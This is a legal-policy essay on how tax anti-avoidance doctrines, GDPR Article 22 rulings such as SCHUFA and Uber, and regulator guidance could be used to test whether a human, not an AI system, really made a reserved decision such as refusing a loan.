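# Tax anti-avoidance doctrines as models for testing whether a human or an AI system really decided

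## Why a limit on AI decisions needs a test of substance

Tax anti-avoidance doctrines are legal tests for transactions that follow the wording of a tax law but defeat its purpose. American courts have developed them since the 1930s, and legislatures in several countries have enacted versions of them. They let a court look past the form of a transaction, including its documents, its labels and how the parties divided it into steps, to what the parties actually did. Laws that limit what firms and states may hand over to artificial intelligence are open to the same kind of avoidance. For example, if a law requires a human to make a certain decision, a firm could arrange for a human to appear to make it while an AI system actually does.

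A delegation limit is a legal rule that reserves a kind of decision, or a real part in it, for human beings. An example is "Only a human being may refuse an application for a consumer loan." One reason people want such limits is that somebody who loses a home over a decision has some claim to have a person hear their objection and answer for the result. Another is that a person may catch an error that a model would repeat in every similar case. Some writers also worry about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions hand over one decision after another.

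A lender that would rather let its credit model decide can get around the loan rule by splitting the decision or renaming it. To split it, the lender can have one model sort applications into queues, another pick the applicants who must send more documents, and a third close any file that stays incomplete for ten days. Nobody ever refuses a loan, but the applicants whom the models rank low never get one. To rename it, the lender can have the model issue an "eligibility status" and keep applicants with the wrong status from reaching the application form.

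The lender's simplest way around the limit is to keep the refusal, call the model's output advice, and have an officer sign it. The officer signs several hundred a day and has never disagreed. Lawyers would look here at the human step, the point at which a person reviews, approves or signs what an AI system produced, and this lender can prove it has one.

None of this is evasion, which means breaking a rule and hiding the breach. A lender that forged the officer's signature would be evading the limit. Avoidance keeps to the letter of a rule and defeats its purpose. (Choosing the cheaper of two courses that the law leaves open is neither, and most tax planning is of that kind.)

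In legal theory, a rule attaches consequences to facts that anyone can check beforehand, such as a signature on every refusal. A standard states the aim, such as "a person must really decide", and leaves a judge or regulator to apply it afterwards. Rules are easy to follow and enforce, but they also show a well-advised firm exactly what paperwork it has to produce. A test of substance is a standard that backs up the rule. Its drawback is that firms can no longer be sure from the wording alone that they have complied.

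### Avoision and the human veneer

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how firms might obey the letter of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, while escaping as much of its burden as they can. The paper calls this "avoision", the legal scholar Leo Katz's term for behavior on the line between avoidance and evasion. Firms have an incentive to do this because bringing a system into compliance can cost up to €400,000, according to estimates the paper cites, while breaking the Act can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue.

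They sort the maneuvers into three tiers. In the scope tier, a firm arranges its product so that the Act does not apply. In the exemptions tier, it claims an exemption, for instance by running commercial work as scientific research. Their precedent is Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from whaling limits. In the categories tier, the firm accepts that the Act applies but seeks a category with lighter duties. For example, it might market a system for schools, which would count as high-risk, as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

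The maneuver most like a token signature belongs to the scope tier. The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based" and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Software that only advises, and has no effect until a person acts, runs partly "on humans" and arguably has no autonomy. So a firm could place a person between the model's output and its effect, a "human veneer", and argue that the result is not an AI system under the Act. With a "human wrapper", the model also runs outside the EU, where a person reads its output, and only that person's decision reaches the EU.

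Yew and colleagues object that people over-rely on AI advice, so adding a nominal human may not reduce the risk. They also point out that the system would then fall outside the Act, so the human-oversight measures in Article 14 would no longer be obligatory. The firm would be using a nominal human to avoid the duty to make human oversight effective.

The veneer argument is weaker as a reading of the Act than it sounds, because the same definition lists "recommendations" among an AI system's outputs, and "varying levels" of autonomy presumably include low ones. The argument would be much stronger under a law that covered only decisions that AI controls. Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI policies that would apply only where AI is the "controlling" factor in a consequential decision.

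The paper found little documentation of avoision by firms. To be included in its taxonomy, a behavior had to comply with the letter of the Act, run against its intent, and make economic sense for the firm, but no one had to have observed it. The paper relies on precedents from other fields and acknowledges that courts, which had not yet interpreted the Act, may make some of the maneuvers implausible.

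Data protection law offers something closer to an observed case. *You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) examines a deal in which Google and Mastercard combined user data using secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets two parties compute on joint data without showing it to each other. The technique supported the claim that privacy law did not cover the data. Because the deal concerned data rather than decisions, the case for an anti-avoidance test of AI authority rests, for now, mostly on incentives and analogy.

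### What Mrs. Gregory did

The analogy starts with *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that American judges usually cite first when they look past a transaction's legal form. In 1928 Mrs. Gregory owned all the stock of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares of another company, Monitor Securities. She saw a chance to sell the Monitor shares at a large profit and wanted the money herself. The direct way was for United Mortgage to sell the shares and pay her the proceeds as a dividend, but then the company would have owed tax on the gain and she would have owed a surtax on the dividend.

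Instead, on September 18, 1928, she formed the Averill Corporation in Delaware. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its shares to her. On September 24 she dissolved Averill and received its only asset, the Monitor shares. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33, deducted a cost of $57,325.45, and reported the difference of $76,007.88 as a capital gain. Averill had existed for six days and had done no other business.

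The Revenue Act of 1928 exempted a shareholder's gain from tax when she received stock under a "plan of reorganization". It defined a reorganization to include a corporation's transfer of all or part of its assets to another corporation, if immediately afterwards the first corporation or its stockholders controlled the second. United Mortgage transferred part of its assets to Averill, and Mrs. Gregory, United Mortgage's sole stockholder, controlled Averill immediately afterwards, so her plan met every element of the definition.

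The Commissioner of Internal Revenue disregarded the transfer through Averill and taxed Gregory as if United Mortgage had paid her a dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals, which heard the dispute first, took her side in *Gregory v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*. Averill had issued shares, held property and distributed it, and the Board saw no difference between it and innumerable other corporations. The Board also thought that such a detailed statute left little room for inference.

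The appeals court reversed. In *Helvering v. Gregory*, Hand (1934) answered the Board's point about detail by comparing a sentence to a melody, which is "more than the notes". However precise a statute is, a judge must still read it in its setting. Congress had exempted reorganizations so that businesses could combine, divide or rearrange their holdings without a tax bill, so a readjustment had to relate to running the business. Hand accepted that Averill existed and that title to the shares passed, and he criticized the Commissioner for treating those steps as void, but he held that they were not what the statute meant by a reorganization.

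The Supreme Court agreed on January 7, 1935. The justices set aside the tax motive and asked whether Mrs. Gregory had done "the thing which the statute intended". They found an operation with no business purpose that had only transferred shares to her. In the same passage, they said that a taxpayer's right to reduce or altogether avoid her taxes by means which the law permits "cannot be doubted". Hand had written more bluntly that nobody has even a patriotic duty to pay more tax.

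The two statements are compatible only if the fault was something other than wanting to pay less. The Court found it in the mismatch between what happened and what the statute covered. But the justices also relied on the lack of a business purpose, which is a fact about why people acted, and later courts disagreed about how much purpose and effect should count. *Patel v. Commissioner* (Jones, 2025), a Tax Court opinion, describes how some appeals courts respected a transaction only if it had both a real economic effect and a non-tax purpose, some accepted either one, and others weighed a list of factors.

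If *Gregory* were applied to AI, a lender could take a model's advice, even purely to save on staff costs, as long as the loan officer did what the limit reserves to a human.

### Matching the maneuvers to the doctrines

Several related doctrines grew out of the case. *Judicial Doctrines I*, a US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) text, lists five: substance over form, step transaction, economic substance, sham transaction and business purpose. Sancilio (2013), in *Clarifying (or Is It Codifying?) the “Notably Abstruse”*, treats substance over form as the general principle, and economic substance and step transaction as specialized applications of it. This ordering also works fairly well for testing whether a human or an AI system really decided.

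When a decision is renamed to avoid a limit, a regulator can apply the general principle that legal consequences follow what was done rather than what the parties called it. For example, a regulator could treat an "eligibility status" that shuts an applicant out as a refusal. The principle can also help the regulated party. In a 1918 case that Sancilio cites, the Supreme Court refused to apply the new income tax to a payment that in form accrued after the tax began in March 1913 but in substance accrued before. Similarly, a lender whose software stamps every letter "automated decision" could show that an officer actually made the decision.

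The step-transaction doctrine addresses splitting by letting courts tax formally separate steps as one transaction when they belong together. In *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945), which Jones recounts, a corporation had negotiated the sale of an asset with a buyer. To avoid a large corporate tax, it passed the asset to its two shareholders as a dividend, and they conveyed it to the same buyer. The Supreme Court disregarded the transfer to the shareholders. The lender's sequence of queues, document requests and closed files has a similar structure.

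The token signature resembles the transactions that the economic substance doctrine targets. Congress codified the doctrine in 2010 as section 7701(o) of the tax code. It denies tax benefits to a transaction unless the transaction meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and the taxpayer has a substantial non-tax purpose for it. In an older case that Sancilio describes, a car dealership bought a very expensive computer, leased it straight back to the seller, and claimed depreciation. The court disallowed the deductions because it found no purpose beyond the tax benefit and no reasonable possibility of profit. The purchase did take place, as the officer's signature does, but it changed nothing apart from tax.

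Logging a review that never took place is closer to evasion than to avoidance. The closest tax doctrine is the sham transaction doctrine, which courts generally apply when the claimed activity never happened. But *Judicial Doctrines Used to Combat ATS*, another IRS text, notes that courts sometimes find a sham even when the activity did happen, and that the line between this doctrine and those of economic substance and business purpose is not always clear.

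The general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR, is a backstop to all of these. It is a statute that lets a tax authority deny the benefit of arrangements that abuse the tax law, whatever provisions they use. Canada and the United Kingdom have a GAAR, but the United States does not. An AI law could include a similar rule to cover maneuvers its drafters did not foresee.

### Reasons for trust and for doubt

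Tax law is an attractive model because well-paid advisers have spent ninety years trying to get around its anti-avoidance doctrines, and courts have had to explain, case after case, why one arrangement passed and another failed. A limit on AI decisions would apply in a similar setting, with sharp legal categories, money to save, and regulated parties who know more about their own affairs than the regulator does. Tax judges also start from the premise that most arrangements that save money are lawful, and a sensible AI law would need the same premise.

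These doctrines have a mixed record. Form decides many tax cases, and Sancilio finds that courts apply substance over form in a way that looks "somewhat ad hoc and conclusory". In one appeal he cites, the taxpayer and the government each relied on an earlier opinion by the judge who had written the decision under review. The facts differed, so this does not by itself discredit the doctrine, but it suggests how fine the distinctions are. Eleven years before Congress codified economic substance, the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (1999) warned that it might be hard to separate legitimate business from improper avoidance under such a statute.

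A tax court looks for a change in somebody's economic position, which financial records can show. A delegation limit may protect an act of judgment in an officer's head, which is harder to observe. A missing effect is also weaker evidence than it is in tax. A dealership has no business reason to buy a computer and lease it straight back with no prospect of profit, but an officer who agrees with a good model may be doing her job properly.

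Suppose a law reserves the refusal of a loan to a human being, and two lenders use the same credit model. At both, an officer receives each recommendation and almost always signs off on it, so the lenders have similarly low override rates (the share of all cases in which the person departs from the AI output). Lender A's officers read the file and would have reached nearly all of the same answers without the model, while Lender B's officers accept whatever the model recommends. Only Lender B has handed the decision over, but a regulator who counts signatures will pass both lenders, and one who counts disagreements will fail both.

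## Stating what the limit protects and when the test applies

A regulator can tell Lender A from Lender B only after deciding what the limit is for. If the legislature reserved refusals so that an officer would personally judge each one, Lender B has defeated the limit. But Lender B may have done enough if the legislature only wanted a named employee to answer for each refusal. Tax courts also measure conduct against a purpose, as the Supreme Court did in *Gregory*. So a drafter has to state what the limit protects, and then which arrangements the test applies to.

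### How Canadian courts find a provision's purpose

Canada's GAAR, section 245 of the Income Tax Act, explicitly tests an arrangement against the purpose of the law. The rule applies only if there is a tax benefit, an avoidance transaction and an abuse of the tax law. BLG (2023), a Canadian law firm, describes an avoidance transaction under the rule at that time as one whose primary purpose was to obtain the tax benefit. Plenty of ordinary tax planning meets the first two conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on whether there was abuse. To decide that, a court states the "object, spirit and purpose" of the provision that the taxpayer got around or relied on, and then asks whether the arrangement frustrated it.

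The method is easiest to see in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023). A Canadian company can deduct losses from one year against income from another, but section 111(5) restricts this once someone else acquires control of the company. EY notes that courts had long taken "control" here to mean *de jure* control, which is roughly having enough votes to elect the board. Deans Knight had unused losses when an investor, Matco, gained the power of a majority voting shareholder without acquiring *de jure* control. Matco changed the company's assets, liabilities, shareholders and business, and the company then deducted the old losses from its new income.

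Counter Tax's *Deans Knight Will Have a Serious Impact on Tax Planning* reports that the Tax Court found no abuse but the Federal Court of Appeal did. On May 26, 2023, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed with the appeal court, seven to one. Justice Rowe, writing for the majority, treated a provision's purpose as a concise statement of its rationale. The wording may not reveal the whole rationale, so a judge also looks at related sections and the Act as a whole, as York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023) explains. Justice Rowe concluded that Parliament wanted to stop unrelated parties from taking over a company to set its losses against another business's income. Matco's deal had produced that outcome while, in the Court's words, "narrowly circumventing the text".

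Justice Côté dissented. Parliament had chosen *de jure* control as its test, and she thought the majority had stretched the Act too far beyond its words. MLT Aikins' *Recent SCC decision shows a willingness by the court to interpret GAAR* reports that she recalled an earlier judge's description of the GAAR as a weapon with unpredictable effects on legitimate planning. Her objection has some force, because a control test draws a boundary and people who stay outside it normally expect to be left alone. Parliament later added section 256.1 to stop this sort of planning, but that supports both sides, since it confirms that Parliament disliked the result and also suggests that the older provision had a gap.

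A signature requirement in an AI law would raise the same dispute. Suppose the law requires only that a loan officer sign every refusal. Lender B can argue, following Justice Côté, that the legislature chose signatures because they are easy to check. The regulator can argue, following Justice Rowe, that nobody would demand a signature for its own sake. The drafter can prevent most of this dispute by stating the requirement's purpose in the law and specifying whether a signature is conclusive or only evidence.

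### Four purposes and one benefits office

People who want to keep a decision in human hands may be after quite different things:

- Somebody should be answerable for the decision, meaning that others can question that person about it and that a bad decision costs them something.
- The person affected should be able to contest the decision before someone who can change it.
- Human beings should stay competent to make such decisions, so that an institution could carry on if its model failed.
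- Power should stay in human hands, meaning that people choose the criteria for such decisions and can change them.

Suppose a law says that only an official may end a person's disability benefit. A benefits office buys a model from a supplier, which retrains it every few months and doesn't tell the office how it weighs a case. One senior official signs all the terminations the model proposes, about two hundred a day, and has never turned one down. Her name is on every letter, and she loses her post if too many terminations prove wrong. Anyone who objects keeps the benefit until a hearing a week later, where another official decides the case afresh without seeing the model's output.

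If the law is there to make somebody answerable, the office complies or comes close. The official bears the consequences of decisions she hasn't studied, much as a minister does for a department. (One might doubt whether she can answer questions about any particular case. A law that cared about this could require her to give reasons.)

The office also does well if the purpose is to let people contest the decision. It probably does better than an office where officials study every file and then hear no objections. The weak point would be claimants who are too ill to object, so a regulator would want to know how many of the people who lose the benefit get a hearing.

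The verdict changes if the limit is meant to preserve human competence. The senior official gets no practice in assessing disability, and the hearing officers see only the cases that come back. The office could fix this by having its staff decide every twentieth case without the model. That would not help the other nineteen claimants, and a regulator who thought the law was meant to ensure answerability would find it pointless.

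The office fails most clearly if the law is meant to keep power with humans. Each time the supplier retrains the model, who keeps the benefit and who loses it may change, and nobody in the office chose the new dividing line or could describe it. Hearings don't fix this, because they correct cases one at a time. But an office whose officials wrote the criteria and could change them might satisfy this purpose even if no person ever opened a file.

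So the same facts pass the test under two of these purposes and fail it under the other two, and the words "only an official may end a benefit" fit all four. A judge using Justice Rowe's method would look for the purpose in the rest of the statute and its history, and could probably find some support there for each. It would be better for the legislature to choose. If it chooses more than one purpose, it should also say whether defeating one of them is enough to break the limit. A phrase like "to promote trustworthy AI" wouldn't help, because a lawyer could reconcile almost any arrangement with it.

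### The word "relevant" in section 7701(o)

In American tax law, a court decides whether the anti-avoidance test applies to an arrangement before it applies the test. This relevance threshold comes from the opening words of section 7701(o)(1), which Jones quotes in *Patel*: "In the case of any transaction to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant". A transaction must meet the doctrine's two conditions only if the doctrine is relevant to it. The conditions are that the transaction "changes in a meaningful way" the taxpayer's economic position and that the taxpayer has "a substantial purpose" for it, both "apart from Federal income tax effects".

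Congress enacted these words in the Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010. The House committee wanted more clarity and uniformity. By joining the two conditions with "and", Congress ended the disagreement among appeals courts over whether one was enough. Congress was also reacting to a 2004 trial court ruling in *Coltec Industries v. United States*, which suggested that judges would violate the separation of powers if they used the doctrine against a taxpayer who had complied with the code. An appeals court vacated that ruling in 2006.

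Congress did not define "relevant". It told courts to determine relevance "in the same manner as if this subsection had never been enacted", which sends them back to the older cases. But judges in those cases either applied the doctrine or didn't, without explaining when it was relevant. The legislative history gives some help. According to Mondaq's *Court Wins Give IRS Stronger Hand On Economic Substance*, the Joint Committee on Taxation explained that the new rules should not disturb "certain basic business transactions", such as financing a business with debt rather than equity, even where a firm chooses between real alternatives largely for tax reasons.

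### Project Soy

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* on April 21, 2026, and the outcome depended on the threshold. Liberty Global, Inc., an American telecommunications company with a British parent, held a majority stake in the Belgian company Telenet Group Holding through subsidiaries. The group planned to sell the stake to the parent at a gain of $2.4 billion.

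Under the tax code, the seller could treat this gain as a dividend, up to the amount of the Belgian company's "earnings and profits", and deduct that dividend under section 245A. Higher earnings therefore meant less tax on the sale. Ordinarily the American owner would have paid tax on those earnings in the year they arose, but the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 taxed them only if the owner still held the company on the last day of its tax year. A group that created earnings in late December and sold the company before the year ended could use them for the deduction and never pay tax on them.

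Liberty Global and its advisers planned four steps, under the code name Project Soy:

1. On December 26, 2018, Telenet Group, the operating company beneath Telenet Group Holding, reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion. This gave the holding company a monetary claim against it.
2. The holding company bought a small financing company from Telenet Group for $4, so that the financing company's loans to Telenet Group counted as the holding company's own.
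3. Telenet Group replaced some of its common stock with debt and preferred stock, and changed its legal form under Belgian law. American tax law had treated it as a division of the holding company and now treated it as a separate corporation. The change counted as an exchange on which the holding company had made a gain.
4. On December 28, a subsidiary of Liberty Global sold the stake in the holding company to the British parent for a $3.2 billion note.

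According to the trial judge, the steps before the sale manufactured $4.8 billion of earnings, twice what the group needed to cover the gain. Liberty Global claimed a $2.4 billion deduction and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. The Treasury had tried to close the gap with a retroactive regulation. The trial judge struck it down because the Treasury had issued it without public notice and comment, so the government had to rely on the general doctrine.

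For purposes of the appeal, the government did not dispute that Project Soy complied mechanically with the code. Liberty Global admitted that the steps before the sale failed both parts of the test, because they had neither meaningfully changed its economic position nor served a substantial non-tax purpose. It argued that the test did not apply, because it had built those steps out of basic business transactions such as organizing a corporation and choosing a type of entity.

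The trial judge had answered, "at the risk of tautology", that the economic substance doctrine applies when a transaction lacks economic substance. Two of the three appeal judges upheld the result. Judge Murphy, writing for them, called the argument about a separate threshold "a red herring". He held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the code mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress". This test resembles the Canadian question about abuse. The majority could easily answer it because Liberty Global never claimed that Congress had wanted the deduction to work this way. The majority accepted that Congress can grant a tax benefit to a transaction with no economic substance, as it has for certain export companies, but found no sign that Congress had done so here.

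The majority also judged Project Soy as a whole. The judges reasoned that if one basic transaction could exempt an entire plan, advisers would soon "inoculate" their schemes by including one.

Judge Eid's dissent begins by arguing that the opening words of section 7701(o)(1) would have no effect if the doctrine were relevant whenever a transaction failed the test. She warned that the majority's standard gave the government "a blank check". She surveyed the older cases and concluded that the doctrine is relevant only where the provision that grants the benefit uses a term that depends on economic reality or on the taxpayer's motive, such as "loss", "indebtedness" or "reorganization". The date of a company's sale and the choice of an entity's tax classification do not depend on either, so Project Soy would have succeeded under her rule.

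She also made the sharper point that the manufactured earnings could not be artificial on December 28 if the government would have taxed them as real had the group sold on December 31. The best reply is probably that the case didn't depend on whether the earnings were real. In the trial judge's account, Congress had tied the deduction to the yearly tax on foreign earnings, and Project Soy separated the two.

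On August 17, 2026, the full Tenth Circuit issued an order declining to rehear *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). Three of the twelve judges who considered the request, Hartz, Tymkovich and Eid, would have granted it. Liberty Global disclosed in November that it intended to petition the Supreme Court, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Latest Tax Updates* (2026), whose December 2 report mentioned no filing. The suit was only about a refund, and the appeal opinion imposes no penalty. The Justice Department is pursuing about $284 million in unpaid tax and penalties for 2018 in a separate action.

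### The separate inquiry in *Patel*

The Tax Court had reached the opposite conclusion on the threshold question five months before the appeal decision. In *Patel*, decided on November 12, 2025, Jones held that the statute requires a relevance determination and that this determination "is not coextensive with the two-part test". Jones expressly disagreed with the trial judge in *Liberty Global*.

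To decide whether the doctrine was relevant, the Tax Court looked for earlier cases of the same kind. The Patels had deducted payments to small insurance companies that they had set up themselves. The court found the doctrine relevant because courts had applied it to insurance arrangements for decades, including ones where a business insured itself through its own subsidiary. Cases that the taxpayer had won counted too, since a court that runs the test must think it applies. The Patels then failed the test, so the separate relevance inquiry didn't help them.

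Tax advisers did not find the two decisions reassuring. Alston & Bird (2026) point out that the Tenth Circuit gave no test for relevance, and Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court on economic substance doctrine* (2026) describes the ruling as in tension with the Tax Court's. The Tax Court generally follows the regional appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's appeal, so, as Mondaq observes, it could apply different thresholds to different taxpayers. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported a rehearing, arguing that Congress had put the word "relevant" in the statute as a guardrail and that the panel had removed it.

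### A threshold, a list or neither

The drafter of an AI law could not usefully copy section 7701(o)'s instruction to decide relevance as courts did before, because no court has spent decades deciding when a human really made a decision. The drafter can instead write a threshold, list exempt routine uses, or do neither.

With no threshold, the test covers every reserved decision that software touches. Nobody can avoid it by first arguing that it doesn't apply, so it would catch an arrangement like Project Soy, whose designers admit that it fails the test. But the test would also cover a loan officer who studies a file, adds up the applicant's debts on a calculator and refuses the application. Her employer would need records to show that she had made the decision herself. She would pass, but the lender would have to pay for thousands of such records, and some lenders would stop their staff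 from using calculators.

A list of exempt uses, such as arithmetic, spelling, translation and sorting the mail, is the most predictable choice. The drafter should put it in the statute, since the trial judge in *Liberty Global* gave little weight to examples that appeared only in a committee report. But a firm can assemble a reserved decision out of exempt parts. The lender's queues, document requests and closed files would each pass as routine office work. The majority's answer to Project Soy would work here too, so that a use loses its exemption when it belongs to a process that produces a reserved outcome. A list also goes out of date quickly. Translation software that once rendered an applicant's letter word for word may later summarize it and omit an important sentence.

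Judge Eid's approach suggests a threshold based on the limit's wording. The test would apply where the limit's verb describes an act of judgment, such as "decide" or "assess", but not where it describes a formality, such as "sign" or "send". Legislatures could then control whether the test applies by choosing the verb, which would also address Justice Côté's worry about overriding a deliberate choice of form. However, firms would keep arguing about verbs in between, such as "approve". If judges also followed Eid in examining each step separately, they might find no refusal anywhere in the lender's queues.

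The Tenth Circuit's standard would catch the queues, because it applies when the whole arrangement produced a result the legislature meant to prevent. But it has a different defect as a threshold for AI authority, in that the regulator would have to settle the whole case to find out whether the test applies. If the purpose of the limit is that a human should really decide, asking whether an arrangement defeats that purpose is the same as asking whether a human really decided.

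A useful threshold needs a different criterion from the test, preferably one a firm can check in advance. One candidate is whether an AI system's output reached the person before they decided, or determined which cases reached them. Lender A and Lender B would both cross this threshold, which is acceptable because crossing it only means that the test applies. A lender whose officers decide first and then run the model to look for mistakes would stay below it unless the model's findings could change the result. The calculator would still cross it, so the drafter would also need a short list of exempt uses, with the condition that a regulator looks at the whole process.

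The right threshold also depends on what the limit protects. If the aim is to give each applicant somebody to argue with, a small lender with a bad process matters as much to its applicants as a large one does. If the concern is power, it would make more sense to count the decisions a single model shapes across the whole market, and a legislature might reasonably exempt the small lender.

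## Looking past the label: when advice counts as a decision

Once a test applies, a firm's usual defense will be that its model only gives advice. Tax courts often hear similar arguments, because the name of a payment or transfer can determine who owes tax on it. They accept some labels and reject others, and two U.S. Supreme Court cases about leased buildings show why.

### A loan in one case and a sale in the other

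Both cases concerned a sale-and-leaseback, in which the owner of a building sells it and immediately rents it back. If the sale is genuine, the buyer owns the building and may deduct its depreciation, the value it loses each year. But if the arrangement is really a loan, the "price" is the money lent, the "rent" is repayment, and the seller still owns the building.

In *Helvering v. Lazarus & Co.* (1939), the Supreme Court treated a sale and leaseback as a loan. A department store had transferred title to its three buildings to a bank, which acted as trustee for investors, and leased them back for 99 years with options to renew and to buy. The "rent" served as interest, and a "depreciation fund" required by the lease would repay the loan over a stated period. Here the taxpayer asked the Court to look past the form, because it was claiming depreciation on the buildings. The Commissioner argued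 that only the holder of legal title could take the deduction.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the form of a sale and leaseback in *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978). Worthen Bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, wanted a new headquarters, but banking rules kept it from raising the money in the ordinary way. It sold the building in stages during construction to Frank Lyon Company, a distributor of home furnishings, and leased it back for 25 years. Lyon put in $500,000 and borrowed $7,140,000 from the insurer New York Life. The bank's rent equaled Lyon's mortgage payments. The bank could buy the building back on four dates for the unpaid mortgage plus Lyon's $500,000 with 6% interest.

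The Commissioner concluded that Lyon had lent the bank $500,000 and otherwise just passed the bank's payments on to New York Life. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Justice Blackmun's majority opinion lists some two dozen facts in Lyon's favor, and these seem to have carried the most weight:

- Lyon alone owed the money to New York Life, and would have had to pay if the bank failed.
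- The bank could not lawfully use the simpler arrangement, and its federal regulator required an independent owner.
- Lyon was independent of the bank (though its majority shareholder sat on the bank's board) and had won the deal against other bidders.
- The bank could walk away after 25 years and leave Lyon with the building and a large ground rent to pay.
- The government probably lost little or no revenue, because the bank could have claimed the same depreciation if it had kept the building.

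Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought most of this was irrelevant and asked who would gain or lose if the building's value changed. Since the bank could take the building back just by paying off the financing, Lyon would get the same return whether the value rose or fell. Stevens therefore considered the bank the owner and Lyon one of its two lenders.

Under the majority's rule, the form governs as long as the lessor keeps "significant and genuine attributes" of a traditional lessor. A regulator could similarly ask whether a loan officer keeps significant and genuine attributes of a person who decides, but it is difficult to choose which attributes should count. Blackmun put most weight on liability and Stevens on control. The benefits official who signs every termination bears a fair amount of liability but controls very little. If a limit exists to keep power or judgment with people, Stevens's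 focus on control is the better test.

One of Blackmun's reasons applies poorly to the question of who decided. Banking rules explained why Worthen used such an odd structure, and this made the structure look genuine. But if the law requires a lender to have an officer in place, that explains only why the officer is present, and it would explain her presence even if she decided nothing.

### A credit score that was already a decision

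The best-known test of this kind for automated decisions is Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that firms could rely on the contract exception more easily, but it kept the word "solely".

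A rule limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing seems easy to avoid by adding a person. The EU Court of Justice dealt with one version of this problem on December 7, 2023, in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

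The Court held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score, if a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It also relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

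The Court then considered what would follow if the score were only a preparatory act and the bank's refusal the only decision. It saw a "risk of circumventing" Article 22 and a gap in legal protection. The applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score. So the two firms together could do what neither could do alone, and nobody would owe her an account of it. (How far a regulator may join the acts of separate firms is a question for the step-transaction doctrine.)

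This is close to Judge Hand's method in *Gregory*. The Court interpreted one word in light of the provision's purpose, and did not have to find that SCHUFA or the banks had set out to avoid anything. Its reasoning fits a limit meant to let people contest decisions. The same result would have been harder to reach if the limit had been meant to make somebody answerable, because the bank was answerable for its refusals.

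The ruling doesn't define "strongly", and readers have already paraphrased it differently. According to a Dutch government statement published by the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the rule applies when the outcome depends mainly on the score, even if a human takes the final decision. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), describes a third party that bases its decision on the score "in a decisive way". A bank that gives the score 40% of the weight might draw on it strongly without depending mainly on it. The finding about refusals also suggests that a regulator should look at each outcome separately, because a score can settle the refusals while the bank's staff still choose among the applicants who scored well.

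### Uber's reviewers

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed a case in which people really had taken part in the process. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers said software had made the decisions. Uber answered that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that employees in a specialist risk team investigated and decided. A lower court had accepted Uber's explanation in 2021.

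The appeal court disagreed. Uber had not shown what its employees actually did with a flagged case or what qualifications and knowledge they had, and nobody had heard the drivers before deactivating them. The court concluded that human involvement in these decisions was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. In a companion case, it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose information about the earnings profiles and fraud probability scores it used in automated decisions on allocating work and fares.

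Uber seems to have lost largely because it produced little evidence to support its description of the risk team, even though it held the relevant facts. The description might still have been true. The case is therefore a useful precedent for a regulator, but a limited one, because a company with better records might have won with the same reviewers.

### What regulators look for in a reviewer

European regulators tried to describe what those files should show in guidelines adopted in 2018, which the AEPD quotes. Under the guidelines, a firm "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

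The AEPD divides this into four headings: competence (meaning authority), training, independence, and means. An officer might lack independence because her employer caps the number of decisions she may dispute, or because disputing them harms her. Means include time. The AEPD imagines a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, or 21 pages a minute. By the same arithmetic, the official who signs 200 terminations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each.

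*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), pays more attention to how the work affects the reviewer. A red risk score suggests guilt before anyone has opened the file. A screen that offers only "yes" and "no" rules out the tailored solution an official might have found before. In one of its examples, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a human assessor sees that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, a manager can tell that an alert concerns the wrong employee and may have the authority on paper to change it, but nobody has ever told her how to do so in the system.

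Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making*, published in July 2025, also suggests mixing cases that the algorithm did not select into the reviewer's pile, so that she can't assume every case is there for a reason. The document stresses that it is not a checklist.

A related question is whether choosing whom to investigate counts as a decision. In advice from October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) took the view that public bodies may use algorithms to select people for checks without a specific law allowing it. They must first have examined and countered the risk of discrimination, and a person must then make a meaningful assessment of what follows. This is sensible if being selected has no effect on the person, but less convincing if an investigation freezes their benefit for three months.

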